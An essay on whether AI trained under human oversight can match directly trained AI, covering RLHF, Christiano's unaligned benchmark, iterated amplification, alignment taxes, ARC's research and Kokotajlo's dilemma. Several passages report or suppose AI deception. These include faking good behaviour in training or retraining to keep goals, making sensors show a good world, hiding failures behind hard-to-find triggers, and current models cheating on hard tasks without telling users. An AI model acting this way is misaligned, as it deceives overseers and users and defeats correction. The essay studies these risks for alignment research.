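# Can AI trained under human oversight perform as well as AI trained without it?

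## What is being compared, and two kinds of competitiveness

Developers train a neural network by setting it a task, scoring its attempt, and adjusting its internal numbers so that the next attempt scores a little higher. A computer can produce the score, for example by checking whether the network guessed the next word of a text or whether a program it wrote passes its tests. A person can also produce it by looking at what the network did, perhaps with another model's help, and judging whether that was acceptable. Many proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, rely on this kind of human judgement. If a rival trains on whatever signal gives the best results, can a developer who relies on human judgement build an equally capable system for roughly the same money and time?

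Direct training uses whatever signal gives the most capability, with no step meant to keep the system aligned. In overseen training, the signal comes from the judgement of people, or of people assisted by models, about what the system does and why. Whoever or whatever does the judging is called the overseer. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are trained partly in each way.

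### How developers train a large model

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers have the network predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. They minimise $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, which is larger when the network gives the true next token a lower probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. It has learned a great deal about the world, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes it as generally not yet suited to practical use.

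Everything after that is called post-training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers. They then have it write several answers to the same prompt, ask people to rank them, and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the ranking. The reward model usually gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three points means about 95 per cent. Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps it from producing text that the reward model overrates. In production, according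 to the same textbook, developers usually keep collecting preferences and retraining.

One shortcut is direct preference optimisation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes among the one-stage methods. It trains directly on the rankings, without a separate reward model. The reason for learning a reward from people predates chatbots. Nobody can write down the reward for most real tasks because, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) put it, users have only an implicit understanding of what they want.

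For some tasks, though, a program can grade the model's attempts. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these results as the score, so no person needs to look at each attempt. Developers use it heavily to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

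*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how the stages fit together. Their group, centred on the Allen Institute for AI, released the data, code and intermediate versions of a whole model family. The family's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 chips, with roughly 47 days for pretraining and its follow-on stages and 9 for post-training. At two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, compared with hundreds of millions for a leading commercial system.

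Pretraining is clearly direct training, and so is reinforcement learning on checkable results. Training on human rankings counts as overseen training, but the oversight is limited because raters see a reply and mostly cannot find out why the model wrote it. Developers also use preference methods for purposes that have little to do with safety. For example, Ettinger and colleagues tune their reasoning model on preference data to improve its reasoning, and report gains from that stage. So a technique's name does not determine whether it counts as direct or overseen training.

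*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that developers now often skip preference tuning for agents and for reasoning with checkable answers. It also cautions that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reward attempts it never makes. If that is right, much of an overseen model's ability today comes from the direct training that came first.

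### The unaligned benchmark

Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human preferences and was then at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that alignment researchers should keep in mind a concrete, possibly unaligned system that an aligned one has to compete with. He calls this system the unaligned benchmark. He considered several and worked one out in detail.

The system has three parts, all trained at the same time. A generative model learns to predict what the system will observe after each action it takes. A reward function learns to predict the scores people give to sequences of actions shown with their predicted observations. Developers show people the sequences that the system rates as most promising. The third part is a policy, which proposes actions, paired with a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given point.

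The policy and value function are trained roughly as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. The system searches ahead through possible actions, using the generative model to simulate what would follow and the reward function to score it. The policy then learns to predict the actions the search finds, without searching, and the value function learns to predict the search's value estimate. The next search starts from these better guesses, so it reaches further. Christiano thinks that with very powerful networks, such a system could plausibly outcompete people decisively.

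People supply the reward in this system, but it is still unaligned because of the limits on what they can judge. As the system improves, they can no longer understand the reasons for its individual actions, so they have to score it by whether the results look good. Christiano has used the example of an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a particular way and justifies this with physics nobody can follow. The overseers can approve the plan and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up every option of that kind.

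Judging by results is dangerous because people see the results through cameras, reports and other instruments. What reaches a sensor is far less constrained than the world itself, so it will often be easier to make the sensors show a good world than to make the world good. In Christiano's view, scoring the system on whether people remain in control does not help, since the overseers can only tell whether they appear to be in control. The search increases the danger because it looks for whichever sequence scores highest, and a well-hidden deception scores very high.

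He separately worries that a network could learn a somewhat wrong goal, since many different internal goals would produce good behaviour on the training data. If the network understood that looking helpful was to its advantage, it could behave well in training and then quite differently once the situation changed. The reward function can also go wrong by giving high scores to bad outcomes unlike anything in training.

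Christiano wants a variant of this machine that performs nearly as well and never does anything terrible. His research plan keeps the powerful learning and strengthens the overseers, mainly through amplification, in which a person splits a question and hands the parts to copies of a model. The plan must also rule out rare catastrophic behaviour, all without adding much overhead. Like his 2018 machine, present-day language models combine a large predictive model, a learned reward, and reinforcement learning that strongly optimises for that reward. They differ somewhat in design, since the pretrained predictor itself becomes the policy, usually with no separate tree search.

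### Why matching the benchmark matters

A developer can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, as Christiano points out, so the question is how much a developer has to give up for safety. In 2017 he argued that this should be very little, because developers compete with each other. If the only known way to keep a system aligned makes it notably weaker or more expensive, developers who use it will have worse systems than those who do not, and by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. One careful developer cannot fix this, so an uncompetitive method helps only if everyone able to build such systems coordinates to hold back.

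Regulation could in principle arrange that, but Christiano thinks it would be hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, because a state that handicaps its own AI industry risks falling behind a less cautious one. He expects societies to accept some competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety, and thinks developers who are ahead could absorb a gap about as large as their lead. But the larger the disadvantage, the harder it is to coordinate.

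*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote when he worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives a commercial example. OpenAI launched its image generator, DALL·E 2, with conservative safety restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and won wider adoption. Leike calls this only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. He argues, independently of this example, that customers can switch between language models so easily that being even 10 per cent more expensive than a rival might be prohibitive in the long run.

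Christiano would count a method as a success if its extra cost, as a percentage of the system's cost, falls towards zero as systems grow. If alignment adds $20 million to the cost of a $100 million system and $200 million to the cost of a $10 billion one, the percentage has dropped from 20 to 2. He chose this demanding standard partly to guard against self-deception. Researchers can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but when it isn't, they can't tell how far short it falls, and it is tempting to assume that the shortfall will be acceptable.

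The standard may well be stricter than good outcomes require. If it is unattainable, that will be very hard to prove, so researchers could spend years pursuing it when a method that fell short of it would have been good enough.

### Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness

"Competitive" can mean at least two things, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates. A scheme has training competitiveness if developers with a reasonable lead could complete the training and still have some of that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system, supposing the scheme works, could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

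Two hypothetical schemes show how a scheme can have one kind of competitiveness without the other. Suppose direct training takes 12 months and $1 billion to produce a system that completes 80 out of 100 sample jobs. Suppose also that a careful developer is six months ahead of everyone else.

Under the first scheme, people approve or reject the model's work during training. This adds one month and $60 million. The developer still has a five-month lead, so the scheme is training competitive. But people can judge only the simpler jobs, and the finished system completes 50 of the 100 jobs. Customers go elsewhere for the other 30 jobs that a directly trained system can complete.

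Under the second scheme, panels of specialists break every hard job into parts and check each one. The finished system completes 81 jobs, slightly more than its rival, but the scheme adds 18 months and $3 billion to development. The developer therefore finishes a year behind, despite starting six months ahead. By then, the other system has already shaped the market, or even the world.

Hubinger's assessments of real proposals also separate the two kinds of competitiveness. Imitative amplification, for example, trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. He expects its training to be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Whether the trained model performs well enough depends on whether people can break hard problems into easier parts. He also argues that a proposal's training cost should be compared with that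 of the cheapest method that works. Reinforcement learning in a complicated environment may cost far more than training on text, but that does not make it uncompetitive if text alone cannot produce a powerful system.

### Dates, prices and taxes

Two other vocabularies are in use, and neither quite matches this one. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its competitors, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build and/or operate, and date-competitive if developers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later.

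He separates them because different ones would matter in different futures. If some level of ability triggers very rapid self-improvement inside one laboratory, the outcome depends almost entirely on the date. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it were 100 days late. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, the date hardly matters, and the designs with the best mix of price and performance win. In a long political struggle between factions, the quality of the AI advisers could matter far more than their price.

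Kokotajlo also raises a more pessimistic version of the argument from competition. Among many unaligned systems, at least one will act unethically in ways that aligned systems will not, and this should give it an advantage. So perhaps any plan that has aligned systems compete with unaligned ones is bound to fail. He replies that the advantage may be small, in which case it decides the outcome only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. Small advantages also take time to add up. He hopes for a moderate race to build systems first, slow enough to leave time for alignment but fast enough that small advantages do not decide the outcome.

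Leike instead looks at the alignment tax, which is whatever developers give up or spend to align a system. He divides it into a performance tax (the aligned model does worse at something than an unaligned baseline), a development tax (researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax (the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned enough to release).

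| What the developer may lose | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the finished system | Performance competitiveness | Performance | Performance tax |
| Money and labour to build it | Training competitiveness | Cost | Development tax |
| Time before it is ready | Training competitiveness, as lost lead | Date | Time-to-deployment tax, counted from the pretrained model |
| Cost of running it | No clear place | Cost | Performance tax, as extra computing |
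| Research to find the method at all | Not covered: he takes the procedure as given | Date, if the method is slow to get right | Development tax on future systems, not on today's |

The row on running costs causes the most confusion. A third scheme might add only a month to training and complete 80 jobs, as many as the rival, by producing eight answers to every job and keeping the best. A job that costs the rival's customers $1 would then cost this scheme's customers about $8. Kokotajlo would call the scheme uncompetitive on cost. Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness does not cover this problem, since the training was cheap, and his definition of performance competitiveness covers it only if "filling an economic niche" includes filling it at an acceptable price.

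Leike measures the tax on an aligned model as the percentage of extra computing it needs at the time of use to match the baseline's score. A model that must always draw two answers where one would do has a tax of 100 per cent, and the eight-answer scheme has a tax of 700 per cent. The unit is convenient because a doubled bill means more to a buyer than a loss of three points on a benchmark. It doesn't work when no number of extra attempts would recover the lost ability.

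The standards also differ. Hubinger sets thresholds that a scheme meets or misses, Kokotajlo compares a system with its competitors, and Leike compares a model with an unaligned version of itself. A model could lose 5 per cent of its ability to alignment training, which is an alignment tax, and still be the best on the market.

### The missing twin

Measuring any of this properly would require two models with the same size, data and computing budget, one trained for ability alone and the other under oversight, each by a team doing its best. No leading laboratory appears to have published such a pair. A laboratory would have to pay for a leading system twice, and one of the two would be the unaligned system it had set out to avoid. Outsiders can seldom reconstruct the comparison because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the public knows little about how developers build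 and safeguard most advanced models. Even developers who let anyone download a finished model may not release versions from earlier stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size when they wrote, has no released base model.

The Olmo 3 release comes closer than most to a matched comparison. It includes Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, alongside models that went through the full sequence of post-training. The two groups are still not closely matched. The RL-Zero models have 7 billion parameters, and their developers built them to study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning, with separate versions for areas such as mathematics and code. The developers also deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of the base model's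 training, so the RL-Zero models had been exposed to both before reinforcement learning began.

Experimenters therefore use stand-ins, and the choice of stand-in affects the answer. The most common is the pretrained model, measured before and after alignment training. It is easy to obtain, but using it makes alignment look better than it should, because developers avoid selling base models without further training. Leike reports that human evaluators significantly preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained on human feedback, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. This shows that training on feedback makes a model far more usable. It does not show that alignment puts a developer at no competitive disadvantage, because a rival who cared only about ability would also have done some training for usability.

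For safety training, a better comparison is the same chat or reasoning model just before that step. This isolates the step's effect on performance, but leaves out the effect of any oversight in earlier steps. Experiments on rewarding a model's reasoning use a copy of the same model rewarded only for its final answers. Studies of task-splitting and debate often don't train a competing model, and instead compare the result with a person or model that can see the whole problem.

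When experimenters use a weak supervisor to train a strong model, they take the performance of the same strong model trained on correct answers as the ceiling. This gives a clear measure, but only on tasks where somebody already has the correct answers, and Christiano is worried about tasks where nobody has them.

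## The case that the gap can be made small

Christiano hopes to match the unaligned benchmark by having the system help its own overseers, so that they become more capable as it does. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu describes the goal as AI assistants that, however powerful, can compete with unaligned ones and only try to help their operators. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views.

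Not everyone in the field cares this much about competing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano compared himself with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group far more pessimistic about alignment. People there sometimes describe the goal as an AI that can copy a strawberry without wrecking anything else. Christiano said it is hard even to define competitiveness for a system that makes one strawberry. He guessed that MIRI would settle more readily than he would for an AI that does one thing, partly because it thinks the problem is harder.

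### Iterated amplification

Christiano's method starts with a person, H, and a model, M. In amplification, written Amp(M), H answers a question with M's help. For example, to decide whether a city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones, H asks one copy of M what an electric bus costs over twelve years, asks another how many chargers the depots would need, and combines the replies into a better answer than H or M would have given alone. Developers then train M to produce that combined answer directly, which is called distillation. Next time, H can tackle a larger question, such as how the city should halve its transport emissions, and give M the whole bus question as one part of it.

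In an idealised case, suppose H always asks two subquestions, the first model is useless, and each new model perfectly imitates H working with the previous model. After one round, the model can do what one person could do alone. After two rounds, it can do what a person with two such helpers could do, so it stands in for three people. After $n$ rounds, it stands in for $2^n-1$ people, which is over a million by round 20.

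If the rounds never stopped, M would reach a fixed point where M = Amp(M), and help from M would no longer improve the answers. Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The name contains itself because each person in the tree consults people who consult further people, without end. Hubinger points out that training could reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. Whether such a tree could solve every hard problem is a separate dispute, but researchers can still reason about it as a definite limit.

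Distillation makes the system practical to sell, because the customer gets an answer by running the final model once instead of consulting a million people. The final model is an ordinary neural network with unusually trained weights, so it should take about as much compute to run as a directly trained network of the same size. Each training example in round 20 still takes one person's work and two runs of the previous model, just as it did in round 2.

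Distillation usually loses some ability, since a fast model won't reproduce everything a slow procedure can do. If amplification adds $a$ to the model's ability and distillation then loses $d$, the cycle makes progress only while $a$ is larger than $d$. Zhu describes this as two steps forward and one step back. The step back is also useful. The new model is stronger than the old one but weaker than the amplified old model, which oversees its training. As long as this holds, the overseer has some chance of understanding what it judges.

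### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind had already made this cycle work for the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which uses one neural network as both policy and value function, the two parts that also guide the search in the unaligned benchmark. The policy, $p$, gives each possible move a probability, and the value function, $v$, estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by both.

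Suppose $p$ gives one move a 60 per cent chance and another 10 per cent, but the search finds that the first loses a large group of stones eight moves later, so the program plays the second. Training then raises the second move's probability in positions like this one, so next time the network favours it without a search. The search amplifies the network, and training distils the search back into it. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first published in October 2017, describes the network as chasing a moving target, because each improvement in $p$ also improves the search that $p$ has to match.

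The program started from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). That earlier version had started by studying thousands of human games (DeepMind's announcement, 2017).

Christiano wants to replace the tree search with something that keeps the system aligned, because a powerful search for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not. If a model already tries to do what people want, letting it think for longer or splitting a question among its copies might make it more capable and better aligned. Developers would then get a powerful system by repeating this improvement, without having to write down a reward that captures everything people care about.

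AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score is good evidence that a cycle of amplification and distillation can go from nothing to superhuman play. It is much weaker evidence that AI trained under oversight can perform as well, because AlphaGo Zero had no overseer and the predecessor it beat had learned from people. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted by Axios, concluded that systems based on reinforcement learning can far outperform those that rely on human expertise, which is what Christiano's critics worry about.

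AlphaGo Zero also differs from iterated amplification in an important way. A game of Go always ends with a winner, even if both players play at random, and this result corrects the network when its estimates drift from reality. Charlie Steiner raised this when Christiano reposted his essay in 2019, and Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general. The question about buses has no such result to correct M. If M gives a wrong figure for the chargers and H trusts it, the combined answer will be wrong, and the next M will learn to reproduce it.

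These errors can add up quickly. If an answer depends on 20 subanswers and each is right 99 per cent of the time, all 20 will be right only about 82 per cent of the time. Christiano proposes combining several attempts at the same question, which he calls reliability amplification. Three copies that are each right 80 per cent of the time will give a correct majority about 90 per cent of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller. The extra copies are needed only during training, so customers don't pay for them afterwards.

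### Why the rounds need not add time

Christiano expects iteration to happen in parallel with ordinary training and to take exactly as long, so 20 rounds would not require 20 separate training runs. AlphaGo Zero already works this way, since the network being trained also guides the search that produces its next training data. Similarly, H would answer a question with help from the current version of M, training on that answer would adjust M slightly, and the next person to ask would get slightly better help. If direct training takes a million updates, overseen training should also take about a million across all rounds.

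This deals with the number of updates, but each update could still take more labour and computation, because H has to do some work and M has to run several times to produce one training answer. Hubinger notes that M can take H's place for a fixed share of the questions, or whenever it is confident, which would reduce the human labour. Methods without oversight also need a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 steps of search for every move, and the search in Christiano's unaligned benchmark would be computationally demanding too. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether a person directing copies of M improves it as much per dollar as the best unsupervised search would.

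### Two premises about what a model knows

Amplification makes the overseer more capable, but the overseer also has to find out why the model acted as it did. Otherwise people can still judge the particle accelerator only by whether the results look good. Christiano therefore wants to train the model to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer asks for. Zhu compares the oversight to a tax audit. Thorough checks take too many resources to do every time, so the amplified overseer checks at random and penalises any deception heavily.

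Suppose overseers audit one answer in 100, and a deceptive answer earns one extra point whenever nobody catches it. If audits always catch deception, the penalty must exceed 99 points to make deception a losing strategy. If they catch only half of it, the penalty must exceed 199. No penalty can deter the kinds of deception that audits never catch. Zhu says that describing whatever goes on inside a model in understandable terms is a major open problem, and that Christiano was then working on it more than on any other part of the plan.

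Training a network to explain itself might also make it worse at its main job, because answering questions uses some of its capacity. Christiano discussed this in the comments on *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), in which Kokotajlo argued that such schemes must give up either ability or safety. Christiano proposed training an agent and a question-answerer together from the start, with every update changing both, so that the question-answerer always "knows everything the agent knows". He thought that adding the question-answerer afterwards would work badly because it could not draw on the patterns the agent had learned from its main task. Its answers would then be less informed than the agent's actions, and overseers could not build a good reward from them.

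Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, would have played nearly as well if it had also learned to answer questions. Christiano thought it probably would, and separated the issue into two premises:

- Some network that plays StarCraft and answers questions is only slightly larger than one that just plays. He called this "a key premise for the whole project" and thought it reasonably likely. The network only has to report what it already knows, so the extra work might be a constant amount.
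- Joint training can find that network in only slightly more time. He thought this was probably true.

He called both empirical questions but did not describe the experiments. To test the question of size, researchers could train networks of many sizes, some only to play and others to play and answer questions, and compare how large each kind must be to reach the same playing strength. The premise would look plausible if the combined network had to be 2 per cent larger, but very doubtful if it had to be twice as large and the ratio didn't fall as the players improved. The premise would also be doubtful if the answers kept leaving out things that clearly affected the play, however large the network was. For instance, a player might build defences against a hidden army whenever one exists, yet always deny that there is one.

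A failed training run would not be conclusive, because a suitable network might exist that training cannot find. To refute the claim about training time, researchers would first need such a network, which they might build by attaching a reader to a finished player's internal signals. If joint training then needed ten times as many updates to match it, or reliably converged on answers that sounded good but were false, Christiano would be wrong about training time, even if he was right about size.

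These tests are fairly easy in StarCraft because overseers can check the game's records to see where the hidden army was, but they won't have such records for new physics. Christiano said that most of his uncertainty was about what "know" and "question-answering" mean in detail.

Joint training also affects which data developers can use. In the same discussion, Hubinger defended the bet that language alone is rich enough training data for a competitive first system. Christiano was sceptical that predicting existing text and human demonstrations would be enough, but he didn't think his approach depended on it. Developers can train on whatever other data and objectives they need, as long as they train the question-answerer at the same time. This may be the most important part of the case for a small gap, because overseen training could then use everything that direct training uses, with oversight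 added.

### Three ways to distil

So far, M has learned by imitating Amp(M). Hubinger compares this with two alternatives. In approval-based amplification, M gives an answer, Amp(M) rates it, and training pushes M towards highly rated answers. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed at DeepMind, a person working with the current model judges samples of a new model's behaviour. Developers train a reward model on those judgements and use it to train the new model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The new model then helps people judge its successor. A person assessing a bridge design, for example, could have one copy of the model check the load calculations and another check the costs.

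| | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Demonstrations | Feedback | Feedback |
| Training competitiveness: advantage | A program can score each imitation automatically | Judging is usually easier than producing, so each example may teach more | Keeps the advantage of feedback, and can credit early steps for late results |
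| Training competitiveness: risk | Imitation may teach too little per example | The model's workings may become obscure, so safety checks are harder to pass | The method must cope with many poorly defined tasks at once |
| Performance competitiveness: advantage | Approaches HCH, which is enough if people can split the hard tasks | Can find ideas that no person would produce | Can find such ideas and also learn long-term strategies |
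| Performance competitiveness: risk | May miss whatever trees of people cannot do, such as flashes of insight | Persuasive but bad ideas may win approval | Models at different levels may compete to control the final answer |

The row on persuasive ideas doesn't show how long a bad idea takes to fail. Hubinger points out that if it fails as soon as somebody tries it, developers will notice and can correct the training. If it takes years to fail, approval-based training will look more competitive than it is.

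Long-term credit matters whenever the benefits of early work come late. Suppose a software agent spends its first week writing tests that prevent a disaster in week six. An overseer that rates each day's work separately may undervalue that week, while reinforcement learning over the whole project can give it credit for the result. Christiano replies that the overseer can approve of the tests on the first day because it expects them to be useful later, and that a model weaker than its overseer loses nothing by relying on that forecast. This reply depends on the overseer remaining more capable than the model, which amplification is supposed to ensure.

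The schemes that could produce the most capable models are also the ones whose alignment is hardest to guarantee. The limiting tree for imitation, HCH, consists entirely of people. In the other two schemes, the tree also contains models that have learned to maximise approval or reward, and Hubinger thinks it would be difficult to guarantee that such a tree is aligned. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, he defended imitation by arguing that researchers at least know that a perfect score would mean HCH. Christiano still prefers approval for distillation. Zhu says that imitation mainly serves to get each new model started, and that most of the assurance comes from rewards, questions about the model's reasoning, and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.

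A commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo essay, writing as Ofer, gave a much more pessimistic estimate of how much safe distillation would slow development. He compared the time OpenAI would need to build a general AI with no safety restrictions to the time it would need to build an aligned one, assuming that developers distil only by supervised learning, plus whatever makes that learning safe. He gave a 3 per cent chance that the aligned version would take at most 1.1 times as long, 10 per cent for at most five times, and 60 per cent for at most 100 times. He reasoned that an unrestricted search over possible networks will very likely beat one limited to networks that people can trust. Wei Dai, another commenter, agreed that optimising for efficiency alone should produce more of it than optimising for both efficiency and safety.

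Christiano, by contrast, told AI Impacts that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem so completely on paper that alignment would need no additional engineering. Ofer put the chance of no delay at all at 0.1 per cent. These estimates are far apart, even though they measure slightly different things, and neither comes from an experiment. Christiano bases his on his experience with algorithms, where he says most cleanly stated problems turn out to be either impossible or solvable within some years of effort. If someone proved that no perfect method exists, he would still want to know how large the remaining gap was.

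### ARC's present programme

In the same interview, Christiano doubted that the eventual algorithm would look much like any version of iterated amplification he could then write down, though he expected many of the subproblems to carry over. He later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose present programme looks very different from a tree of people. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan as seen by one ARC researcher, who stresses that he doesn't speak for the whole organisation. Developers would watch a network during training and record the structure that forms in it. They would use this record to estimate, from the network's weights, how often it would do something catastrophic, and then train the network to lower that estimate.

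The plan addresses a weakness that Christiano described to AI Impacts. Developers can search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train the model on those inputs. But a model might misbehave only on an input that is easy to recognise but nearly impossible to construct, like a message with a valid secret signature. The search would never find such an input, so training could never correct the behaviour.

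Random testing is also a poor way to estimate how often rare failures happen. If a failure has probability $p$ and developers test $n$ random inputs, the typical relative error of their estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ when $p$ is small. For a failure that happens once in a billion uses, estimating the probability to within 10 per cent takes about 100 billion tests. Developers would also have to repeat these tests as training changed the model.

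ARC wants to replace testing with what it calls mechanistic estimation, which never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. In the researcher's example, the task is to estimate whether numbers up to $2^{30}$, roughly a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if that count is even and −1 if it is odd, and the scores of 1,000 checked numbers add up to 80. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average for the whole range as 80/1,000, or 0.08. A mechanistic estimator could start by assuming that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another. It would then add only the checked scores, giving an average of 80 divided by $2^{30}$, or about 0.00000007. If that assumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, which researchers can find and give to the estimator.

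The argument for competitiveness uses the Matching Sampling Principle, the conjecture that for any network design and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that design. If the principle holds in a form that covers trained networks, looking inside a model would take no more computation than testing it to the same precision. ARC's best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. Its algorithm uses the weights $\theta$ to estimate the average output $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}f_\theta(x)$ over random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. It works forward through the layers, calculating summary statistics such as the mean and variance at each one.

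Beating sampling is a narrower goal than the one Christiano started with. An estimator that does so makes one safety check practical, but developers would still have to do the extra work of monitoring training, and the model might lose ability when they train it against the estimate. They can't just inspect the finished network instead, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. Christiano hopes the plan as a whole will have "a manageable alignment tax" but gives no figure.

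The perceptron result is for networks with random weights, but dangerous models would be trained networks, which are full of structure. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using that structure, and says that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

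## The case that overseen training will fall behind

Even if ARC finds the examples it is looking for, a developer who wants oversight has to choose training signals partly to make it possible. Pessimists think this will reduce the AI's ability or delay its development too much.

### Kokotajlo's dilemma

*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* is about "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning AI built with roughly today's methods. Kokotajlo's argument goes like this:

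1. The most capable AI will come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives on the best data or in the best environments. Leaving out any of these carries a major penalty.
2. A safety scheme uses its own objectives and data, such as winning debates before human judges or imitating people.
3. If developers train a network from scratch on the safety scheme, it will therefore be weak.
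4. If they build the most capable system first and retrain it for the scheme, they start with something whose goals may be very different from what people want.
5. So developers must give up either ability or safety.

In Kokotajlo's example, the best route to general intelligence is to evolve huge networks in a varied set of video games. The networks reach the level of a dog, then a chimpanzee two years later, then a person with an IQ of 80 two years after that. A network that had only practised debating might be unable to debate a complex topic, while one evolved in the games could. But developers would then have to change the evolved network's goals. He worries that it might understand this and behave well during retraining to keep its existing goals.

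If Hubinger is right that text alone is rich enough training data, a safety scheme that trains on language loses very little performance. He reasoned that the first highly advanced system may mainly be needed to help build the next one. Christiano doubted this, but his own proposal, joint training, avoids both of Kokotajlo's options.

Kokotajlo softened his claim after an exchange with a commenter, John Maxwell. He accepted that retraining is much less dangerous if the best AI comes from predicting text and if predicting text reliably produces networks with no goals of their own. He was sceptical at the time. The writer of a later comment, apparently also Kokotajlo, says that this has turned out to be true enough in practice. He thinks that pretrained language models probably aren't agents and probably don't understand their own situation, and that he should have doubted this less.

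But developers now put pretrained models through a lot of reinforcement learning. Maxwell had argued that reinforcement learning was probably the inferior approach, since it had so few commercial uses. Kokotajlo answered that people could have dismissed neural networks the same way twenty years earlier, when hand-written symbolic programs had the commercial uses. He was right to be cautious, because reinforcement learning on checkable results is now a standard way to build reasoning models. A developer who retrains the most capable model available is therefore retraining one that learned to complete tasks by trial and error. Such a model is closer to the video-game example than a pure text predictor is.

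It may still not be very close. Most of the Olmo 3 reasoning model's training time went to prediction, though leading companies may divide the time quite differently.

People also disagree about how the extra reinforcement learning has affected models' behaviour. *Alignment will happen by default* argues that models are still "really nice and somewhat naive" even though developers keep applying more of it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that make sloppy or unfinished work look good. On very difficult tasks they often cheat, and often don't mention it even to a user who would obviously want to know. These problems mostly occur on larger tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses serious concern about future ones.

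These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because a model could easily be pleasant in conversation and still cheat on a long research task. The cheating also differs from what Kokotajlo feared, a system that does good work until it has a reason to stop. But because of the cheating, developers can no longer assume they are starting from a harmless text predictor, so I think the growth of reinforcement learning partly revives the dilemma.

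Cheating also causes problems for a developer who skips oversight. Customers can't rely on a model that cheats on large tasks, and when no program can check the work, the developer has no good direct signal for training the cheating away. Competent overseers might therefore improve the product on these tasks.

### Judging before the results are in

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human judgement limits how capable a system can become. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They object to training on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its consequences.

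Silver and Sutton argue that training on experts' ratings teaches an agent to do what experts rate highly. They say experts underrate some of the best strategies, especially those that go beyond existing knowledge, so the agent won't discover these strategies, however long it trains. They call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling" and propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant's reward, for example, could combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

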